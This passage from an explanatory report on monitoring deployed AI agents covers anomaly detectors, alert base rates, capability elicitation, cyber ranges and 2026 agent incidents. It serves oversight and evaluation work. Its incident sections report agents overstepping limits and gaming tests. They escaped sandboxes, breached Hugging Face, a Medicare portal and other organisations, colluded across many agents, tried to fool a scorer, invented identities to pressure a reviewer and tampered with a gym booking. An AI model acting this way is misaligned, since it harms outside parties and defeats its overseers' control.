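Other designs intervene sooner. *TrajAD* (2026) checks each step of an agent's work and halts the run before the next one if it detects an anomaly. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance proposal by IBM staff, gives the example of a hospital agent that is supposed to summarise one patient's record but starts querying the whole database. The proposed drift detector would stop the agent and trigger a review.

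The retailer then has to find out whether the agent has gained a capability. It can replay the flagged ticket in a sealed copy of its systems, using the January set-up with the old model, no code tool and an empty memory. If the old version achieves the same result, the agent already had the ability and the unusual ticket probably prompted it to use it. If only the September version does, the retailer can change one component at a time to find the cause. A single replay may mislead because agents vary between runs, and the test is possible only while the developer still offers the old model. If the retailer approves the agent again, it should save the updated inventory for the next comparison.

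### What the published tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of them benign. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the monitoring logs, and Flash then calculated the results using fixed rules. The comparison systems combined existing logging products with a tool that enforces policies.

| Result | MI9 | OpenTelemetry with policy tool | LangSmith with policy tool |
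|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Violations with an early warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempts blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

MI9 performed much better than the other systems, probably partly because it had access to records of plans and memory. But it blocked far fewer attempts than it detected, so its detection rate of 99.81 per cent overstates the protection. Logs that a language model writes to illustrate violations are also likely to be tidier than those of a real support desk. Wang and colleagues say the framework still needs validation in live environments, where behaviour is more complex.

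The scenarios covered attacks and failures such as malicious instructions, poisoned data and unauthorised access. None of the listed types was an agent gaining a new capability, so this test doesn't show how well MI9 detects such changes.

TraceAegis arranges tool calls into a graph of which action led to which, and compares new runs with templates learned from earlier ones. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that it achieved an F1 score above 0.94. F1 combines the share of abnormal runs that a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. The paper adds that TraceAegis requires labelled templates for each scenario, so the retailer would have to prepare new ones whenever the support agent took on a different kind of work, which is when it would most want the detector to work.

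The same paper describes a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and then raised false alarms on 66.7 per cent of benign data. Success on artificial logs may therefore not carry over to real ones.

These systems mostly detect failures and safety risks rather than new abilities. *TrajAD* gives invalid tool settings, endless loops and redundant steps as typical anomalies, which are often signs of poor performance. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts the targets of anomaly detectors into execution failures, safety risks and mixtures of the two. Commercial monitoring has a similar emphasis. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists more than a dozen products, and the difficulties it names include gradual degradation and connecting an agent's output to business results. A deployer that buys one of these systems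 gets behaviour monitoring and would have to build detection of new capabilities on top of it.

### One real event in 100,000 runs

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose the support agent completes 100,000 runs and exports customer records in one of them. The detector catches 80 per cent of such events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of ordinary runs. The 99,999 ordinary runs produce about 100 false alarms and the export produces 0.8 of an alert on average, so less than 1 per cent of alerts are true. The detector also has a one-in-five chance of missing the export.

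| False alarms per 100,000 ordinary runs | Average number of true alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 44% |

Catching every real event would hardly change the second row, because only one alert in 101 would be true. Reducing false alarms matters far more. At this volume, the detector with the 66.7 per cent false-alarm rate would raise more than 66,000 false alarms.

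A detector can score well in tests and still raise many false alarms. If half the runs in a test are abnormal, a detector that catches 94 per cent of them, and is right in 94 per cent of its alerts, has an F1 score of 0.94. It also raises a false alarm on 6 per cent of normal runs, or about 6,000 in 100,000. MI9's reported false positive rate of 0.0121 per cent can't be used in the calculation above, because Wang and colleagues divide false alarms by detections rather than by normal runs. About two-thirds of their scenarios contained a problem, so the many true detections kept that proportion low.

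The number of alerts to check depends on how many runs the deployer handles. At ten thousand tickets a month, the retailer would take ten months to reach 100,000 runs, so it would have about ten alerts a month. One employee could check those, though after a long series of false alarms they might not look very hard at the real one. A bank that handled 100,000 runs a day would have about 101 alerts a day. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares agent monitoring with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical signals, and 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

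Monitoring works better if the agent uses its new ability repeatedly. With 100 exports in the same 100,000 runs, the detector would produce about 80 true alerts and 100 false ones. If each export has an independent 80 per cent chance of detection, the chance of missing three in a row is below 1 per cent. Monitoring is therefore much better at detecting repeated use than at catching the first instance, and the first export could copy the whole customer database.

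The retailer can also use the inventory to choose which runs to check. Suppose an export is possible only through the code tool, which the agent uses in 2,000 of the 100,000 runs. If the detector examines only those runs and its error rates stay the same, it raises about two false alerts and 0.8 true ones, so 29 per cent of its alerts are true.

Rare events don't cause the same problem for comparing inventories, because the code tool is either on the approved list or not, however many times the agent runs. Mistakes come from an incomplete inventory. But the comparison covers only configuration, so it would not flag an agent whose unchanged model had always been able to write malicious software.

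### Why a new action is weak evidence of a new capability

The support agent might translate a ticket into Portuguese for the first time in August because the retailer has just gained a Portuguese customer, even though the model could probably have done so in January. A product recall, a change in the instructions or a clumsy request from a colleague can also produce actions that aren't in the log yet. An alert about a new action is evidence of a new capability only to the extent that new actions are more common when the agent has gained one. For a busy agent that receives unpredictable requests, they may be only slightly more common.

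The opposite case is harder to notice. After the April upgrade, the agent might be able to write a fraudulent message that would fool most customers. If it wrote one, the gateway would record a call to the drafting tool, as it has thousands of times before, so somebody would have to read the text to know that anything had changed.

An ability that the agent never uses leaves no record. If the retailer checks 30,000 runs thoroughly and finds no exports, it has learned something about the agent's behaviour but little about whether the agent could export the data if told to in a ticket. To find that out, a deployer has to test for it.

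Several weak signs together can justify a closer look. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring for loss of control with "indications and warning", a method from the intelligence community. Analysts decide in advance which observable signs would precede an event, then watch for them. The retailer might watch for a refused request to access the shared drive, a first network connection from the code tool and an unusually large file. Any of these may be innocent, but all three in one afternoon would be a good reason to suspend the agent and test it.

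### Cost, privacy and the present limits

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical for a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. The data is also spread across companies that do not share it. A small deployer may need little storage. If each of the retailer's ten thousand monthly tickets takes 20 model calls and each call produces 50 kilobytes of text, the total is 10 gigabytes a month. Reading all of that text is harder than storing it, and having another model read it costs money.

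Recording only a sample of an agent's actions makes monitoring less expensive. Network engineers sample traffic this way, keeping perhaps one packet in a thousand. That is enough to measure the usual mix of actions, but it would miss a single export 999 times in 1,000. Running a lightweight check on every action, and more intensive analysis only on those that look risky, avoids that gap. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing overhead of its real-time safety filters from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. They also advise monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than agents that, say, summarise meetings.

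Logs create their own privacy risk. A complete record of the support agent's work contains customers' names, complaints and invoices, so the retailer must protect it like a second customer database. Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy protections built into a shared log format from the start, covering what companies record, who can read it and how long they keep it. Short retention protects customers but makes late investigations harder, and TechRadar's piece cites one incident from 2026 that went undetected for 72 days. The retailer could delete message texts after a few weeks and keep only the tools, times and destinations for a year. That record would still help trace an export, but not a fraudulent draft.

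*Technical primer* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

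AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, says overseers can monitor a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its external actions and its messages to other agents. A deployer like the retailer can usually count on only the last two. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards that can block or reverse them, will be enough to prevent harm. AISI concluded that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that AISI's tests of unreleased models showed many of these properties weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

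Monitoring may therefore become less reliable even if no one at the retailer changes it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that it is now typical to use one AI agent to monitor another, in part by reading its reasoning, and an upgrade to either could change the result. The retailer can check for this by planting harmless events after each upgrade, such as exporting an invented customer record to an address it controls, and counting how many its monitors catch.

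## Repeated capability tests and what they can miss

Planted events show whether the retailer's monitors work. To learn whether the support agent could export the customer database, the retailer has to give it that task in a sealed copy of its systems and see how far it gets. These tests are the active half of capability monitoring and can reveal an ability before the agent uses it on real customers. But the agent's failure is much harder to interpret than its success, because it may lack the ability or the testers may not have given it a fair chance.

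### From a threat to a test

Testers first choose a threat, since nobody can test for everything. The retailer might worry that a stranger could write a ticket that leads the agent to copy the customer database to an outside address. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that train advanced models, describes several ways to turn a threat into tasks. The one that takes the least work is to run standard tests on the new model and on an older one that testers have already judged safe. Testers can also look for a particular skill that experts think an attacker would need to cause serious harm, or simulate a large part of the attack from beginning to end. The retailer could do all three on a small scale by comparing the old and new models on programming problems, checking whether the agent can find a saved password, and having it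 attempt the whole ten-step export.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities, such as prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also describes current methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. Developers can also keep a version of the model with weaker safety training for use in tests, because the normal version may refuse a task that it could do, and an attacker might find a way round the refusal.

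The testers then compare the results with a threshold, preferably one they wrote down beforehand so that nobody changes it after seeing the score. The retailer might decide to withdraw the code tool if the agent completes eight of the ten steps even once in thirty attempts. Setting the threshold below a full export leaves some margin for attackers who are more skilled than the testers. Developers set thresholds for whole models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's members on the main thresholds for cyber attacks.

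When a reassessment trigger fires, the retailer reruns the test with the same tasks and set-up so that it can compare the scores. It also needs to retest on a schedule. The Forum points out that people keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release, often quickly, so an attack that fails in April may work on the same model by autumn. The Forum suggests treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

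### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's test The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, break into one part after another and take it over. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

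Counting completed steps gave some warning here, as it would with the retailer's ten-step export. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which was a sign that a somewhat better model might finish.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability can occur without a new release. A reassessment trigger based only on the model's name would have missed this jump, so the retailer should record the exact version it is using and ask its supplier to announce every change.

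The range is easier to attack than a well-defended company. It has no security staff defending it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber tests should include active defenders. Until they do, the results apply more to a retailer with two IT staff than to a bank.

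### How many attempts are enough

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time, as the first version of Mythos Preview did on the range. A test with a single attempt will miss the ability 70 per cent of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is 0.7ⁿ, which is about 34 per cent for three attempts and 3 per cent for ten.

Testers usually face the opposite problem, in which every attempt has failed and they want to know how high the success rate p could still be. The conventional answer is the rate at which so many failures in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

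(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overstates the limit when n is small, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Attempts, all failed | Chance of this if the true rate is 30% | Upper 95% limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 34% | 63% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
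| 30 | 0.002% | 9.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 3.0% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 1.0% |

Opus 4.6 failed to finish the range in ten attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent. Mythos Preview finished it three times in ten, which is compatible with a rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The counts of finished attacks are therefore weak evidence that the two models differ, and the average number of steps completed is better evidence. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could also be due to chance. If both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their counts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer version was stronger.

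Ten attempts may be enough to find an ability that works a third of the time, but they are nearly useless for finding a severe failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. A tester would need about 30,000 runs without seeing that failure to put the upper limit on its rate at one in 10,000. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full run of a cyber range with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 30,000 runs would cost more than $2.5 million.

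The acceptable success rate depends on whether someone is deliberately trying to make the agent export data. If the risk is an accidental export during ordinary work, the retailer can multiply the rate by its ten thousand monthly tickets to estimate how many exports to expect. An attacker, however, can keep sending tickets until one works. At a 1 per cent success rate, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and 300 failed tests would be barely enough to rule out that rate. A tester can therefore seldom rule out success by an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did. Limiting how many tickets one customer can send might protect the retailer more than running another hundred tests.

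These calculations assume that the attempts resemble the situation the retailer cares about. If the testers withheld a tool that the real agent has, or stopped each run too early, the 300 failures are evidence only about what the agent can do under those conditions.

### Ordinary and strong elicitation

Stopping a test run too early can hide an ability completely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who capped runs at 10 million would have recorded no completions for any model, including Mythos Preview, however many times they repeated the test.

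AISI also estimates the length of cyber task, measured in human expert time, that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models, increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for security.

An earlier study with Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, found that models released since November 2025 could make use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that about 8 per cent of tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of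 the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

Outside cyber security, the gains are less even. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models much larger inference budgets than usual on five other tests. It also let each model submit up to 999 answers and counted the best one.

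| Test | Usual budget and new budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
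| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Still, a second chance helped on every test, while a bigger budget made little difference on three of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 without it. Attackers often get such feedback automatically, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. A test that allows one attempt without feedback is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do when it can run code, read the error message and try again.

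Counting only the best of many answers can also exaggerate how well an agent will perform in practice. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that models without feedback often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent's medical advice should therefore look at its last answer. In a security test, it is usually right to count the best answer, since an attacker needs only one success.

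Evidence suggests that more computing time does not always reveal more of what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns, with performance levelling off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined. That number has grown over time, though, so a token budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small for this year's. In the 21,730 agent runs reported in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, asking a model for more reasoning often made it less accurate.

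Testers can check whether they stopped too early by comparing the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it. McFadyen and colleagues consider a score nearly flat if it rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the scores of all ten models they examined were still rising faster than that at 50 million tokens. AISI treats a score that is still rising as a lower bound. If the retailer's agent completes four of the ten export steps at half the budget and six at the full budget, the retailer does not yet know how many steps the agent can complete.

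The scaffold, meaning the program around the model, can hide as much of the model's capability as a small budget does. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the public website that goes with the paper, first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with its own scaffold. The model did much better with an updated scaffold that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, especially after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand. The team then declared the test solved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being tested.

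### Tests that models outgrow

CORE-Bench stopped being a useful test because of a change of scaffold, and other tests have stopped being useful as models improved. AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, which each test one or a few skills, includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate how long a task the models can complete.

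AISI keeps the low cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, and accepts that the scores understate what models can do. A retailer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Rerunning the January test unchanged shows whether the agent has improved, but to find out the most it can do, the retailer has to give it whatever budget and tools an attacker might use in September. One test cannot serve both purposes for long, so it is probably sensible to keep a few old tasks for comparison and add harder ones each time the agent completes most of the set.

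Harder tests are also longer and more expensive to build. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says that many tests of specific cyber tasks are starting to saturate, and argues for scenarios that chain such tasks into a full operation. AISI is adding active defences to its cyber ranges because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. RAND also observed one model using progress that a different model had left behind on the target system, which tests that give each model a fresh network would miss. A deployer running several agents on different models might accidentally create the same situation.

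These changes make it risky to write a particular test into a rule. No model had finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, and a later version of that model finished it in most attempts. If a rule named a test that had become too easy, a company that ran it every quarter would comply but learn almost nothing.

### What the tests cost

A single attempt is often cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs on narrow cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Its range runs of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. The total cost grows because good evidence requires many tasks and repeats. Five attempts at each of the 71 narrow tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550 at $10 a run.

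The 21,730 runs behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single pass through GAIA, one of the leaderboard's tests, can cost $2,829 with a leading model. It also cites a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up.

The retailer needs much less than this. Thirty attempts at the export test, at $10 each, would cost $300. Running the test every month and after each of three upgrades or new tools would cost $4,500 a year in computing. Building a realistic sealed copy of its systems and paying somebody to read the failures would probably cost more. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish a comparison on standard tests within days, while a closer look at a dangerous skill takes a few days to a couple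 of weeks. The Forum doubts that simulating a whole threat is feasible for every model, because it takes so many resources.

Cost also affects what companies find. Short runs with a plain scaffold are the cheapest way to test an agent and the most likely to produce a reassuring score. A rule that requires a test but doesn't specify the tools, number of attempts or budget would give companies an incentive to test badly.

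Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At the same $85 an attempt and 30 per cent success rate, a completed attack would cost about $283. This is more informative to a security team than the success rate alone, because the team can compare it with what a customer database is worth to a thief. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's prices, a completed attack would cost only $119 even with a success rate of 1 per cent, though AISI's results give no reason to think that model could finish the range.

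### Who can run which test

Only a developer can test saved copies of a model during training, or a version with its safety training weakened. Tests that compare novices with and without a model's help on dangerous biology need specialists, volunteers and legal precautions, so developers and public institutes should run them. An institute such as AISI can also compare models from competing companies on the same private set of tasks, sometimes before release, as it did with Mythos Preview.

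Unlike any of them, a deployer can test the agent with its own tools, memory and permissions. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers did this, using leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of the institute's own cloud environment. A retailer that did the same would learn how good the model is at finding weaknesses and get a list of them to fix. Inspect, the toolkit that McFadyen and colleagues used, is available to anyone, and in June 2026 AISI announced that it was releasing more of the programs behind its evaluations.

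The developer's safeguards will interfere with these tests. If the retailer tells its agent to steal the customer database and the agent refuses, the retailer learns that the agent is unwilling but little about whether it is able. The retailer can avoid some refusals by disguising the test as ordinary work, such as moving a set of invented customer records to a new server. The agent still has to find the records, get past the permission checks and send the file. A disguised task will not show whether the agent could write malicious software, and a company without security specialists should not try to find out.

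The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents under changes in tools, models and access to resources, and using elicitation to look for emergent abilities. They address that advice mainly to developers and vendors, and suggest that operators refer to it when choosing an agent. But developers and vendors wouldn't know about a change such as the June code tool, so their evaluations wouldn't cover it.

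### Whether published results apply to another agent

Few deployers will build a cyber range, so most will rely on test results published by developers and institutes. Those results describe a model using a particular set of tools, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that fails a test today may pass it with future tools. It adds that testing models one at a time can miss what two of them could do together, for example if one is good at generating ideas and the other at carrying them out.

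When judging its own agent, the retailer can rely more on a published success than on a published failure. AISI used a fairly simple scaffold, so if Mythos Preview can take over a weakly defended network with it, the retailer should assume that an agent on the same model could too, provided the agent can run code and reach the network. The capability inventory shows whether the agent can do both. In January, the support agent had no tool for attacking the network directly, however strong its model, but the published result would apply to it after June.

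If a developer reports instead that its model failed, the retailer needs to know how hard the testers tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against a list of reporting criteria. None of the reports gave full details of the elicitation or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. AISI says that some organisations now publish the token, time and cost limits they set for cyber tests, but not consistently.

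The version tested may also differ from the one released. Some developers test a saved copy from shortly before release, then use automatic measures to check that later changes stayed small. The Forum describes this method as not yet reliable. The retailer could ask its supplier, in the contract if possible, which version it tested, with what tools and safeguards, how many attempts and tokens it allowed, and whether the score was still rising when the test ended. The retailer could then decide which failures to check for itself. For example, if the supplier's testers never gave the model a way to run code, the retailer would know to repeat that test with the June code tool before relying on the result.

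## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Capability tests can themselves do damage. In 2026, agents attacked real organisations while two developers and a public institute were testing or training them. At least one agent in everyday use also tampered with a booking system. Like case reports in medicine, these incidents can prove that something happens and suggest why, but they can't show how often. Each may have had one or more of four causes: the agent had a capability nobody knew about, it had more authority than its job required, somebody had configured its environment wrongly, or its abilities were well known but it did something its operators did not want.

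### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, on ExploitGym, which measures whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sealed environment to contain them. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

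OpenAI's August technical report records several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the research network, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the routes they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

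Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI investigated only after another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, it found that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed the earlier signs and failed to act on them. The detectors had raised alerts, but nobody with the power to stop the tests understood what the alerts meant together.

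Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined why the agents took part in the attack. Two of the researchers work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

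Many of these agents had been given tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI says the agents were searching for the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. On both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

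Unknown capability was part of the cause. The agents found vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time would not have measured that. The agents' willingness to attack also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave its models the standing instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, Codex. This could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. The instructions probably did not make the models much less able to attack, so most of the change was presumably in their willingness.

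### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

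The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The comparison is unreliable because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

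AISI had deliberately given all the agents internet access to download tools, so none of them broke out of its environment. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber filters to be switched off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to exceed its scope to finish the challenge, but in others agents exceeded their scope despite workable instructions. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The agents kept too much authority partly because AISI's view of their capability was outdated.

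### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the access.

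Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

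Anthropic describes the techniques as basic, and the tests existed to measure these skills, so the models' abilities can't have been much of a surprise. In July, Anthropic saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had changed its mind and had also found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

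The new assessment drew partly on reruns of the models from chosen points in the transcripts, with the evidence altered. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic made it clearer that they were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It had seen milder forms of both, but its checks before release had not shown that they could be this severe.

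Anthropic also built a simulated version of the faulty test, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable of the models it compared, so greater capability did not mean worse behaviour in this test. The exact rates are less informative, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke harmful actions and any model that believed it was in a simulation was correct.

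### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website during a research task, not a cyber test. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* explains that the model was supposed to use published statistics to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

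Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, and it used an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff there saw the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister made the breach public later that month and said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information.

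OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If Kwon is right about the sophistication, the agent used a familiar kind of ability on a job that nobody had thought of as dangerous. In that case, unwanted behaviour explains the breach better than unknown capability does.

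### A gym booking

The case closest to the retailer's support desk is also the smallest. ABC News reported in August that someone's AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. In a notice of 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) treated the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves what its user asked for in a way the user did not intend. The ASD did not say in the notice how anyone discovered what the assistant had done.

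ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, limit the agents' access and have a person approve their actions. Approval would probably have prevented this incident if the assistant had asked for it before altering the gym's system and had described the change accurately. A capability test would have been little use to the customer, who presumably did not know that booking a class could involve tampering with the software.

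### Causes and detection times

In the table, "detection" means the moment the organisation running the agent realised what the agent had done. The judgments about causes are based on the accounts above, and some are open to dispute.

| Case | Time to detection | Unknown capability | Excess authority | Configuration error | Unwanted behaviour |
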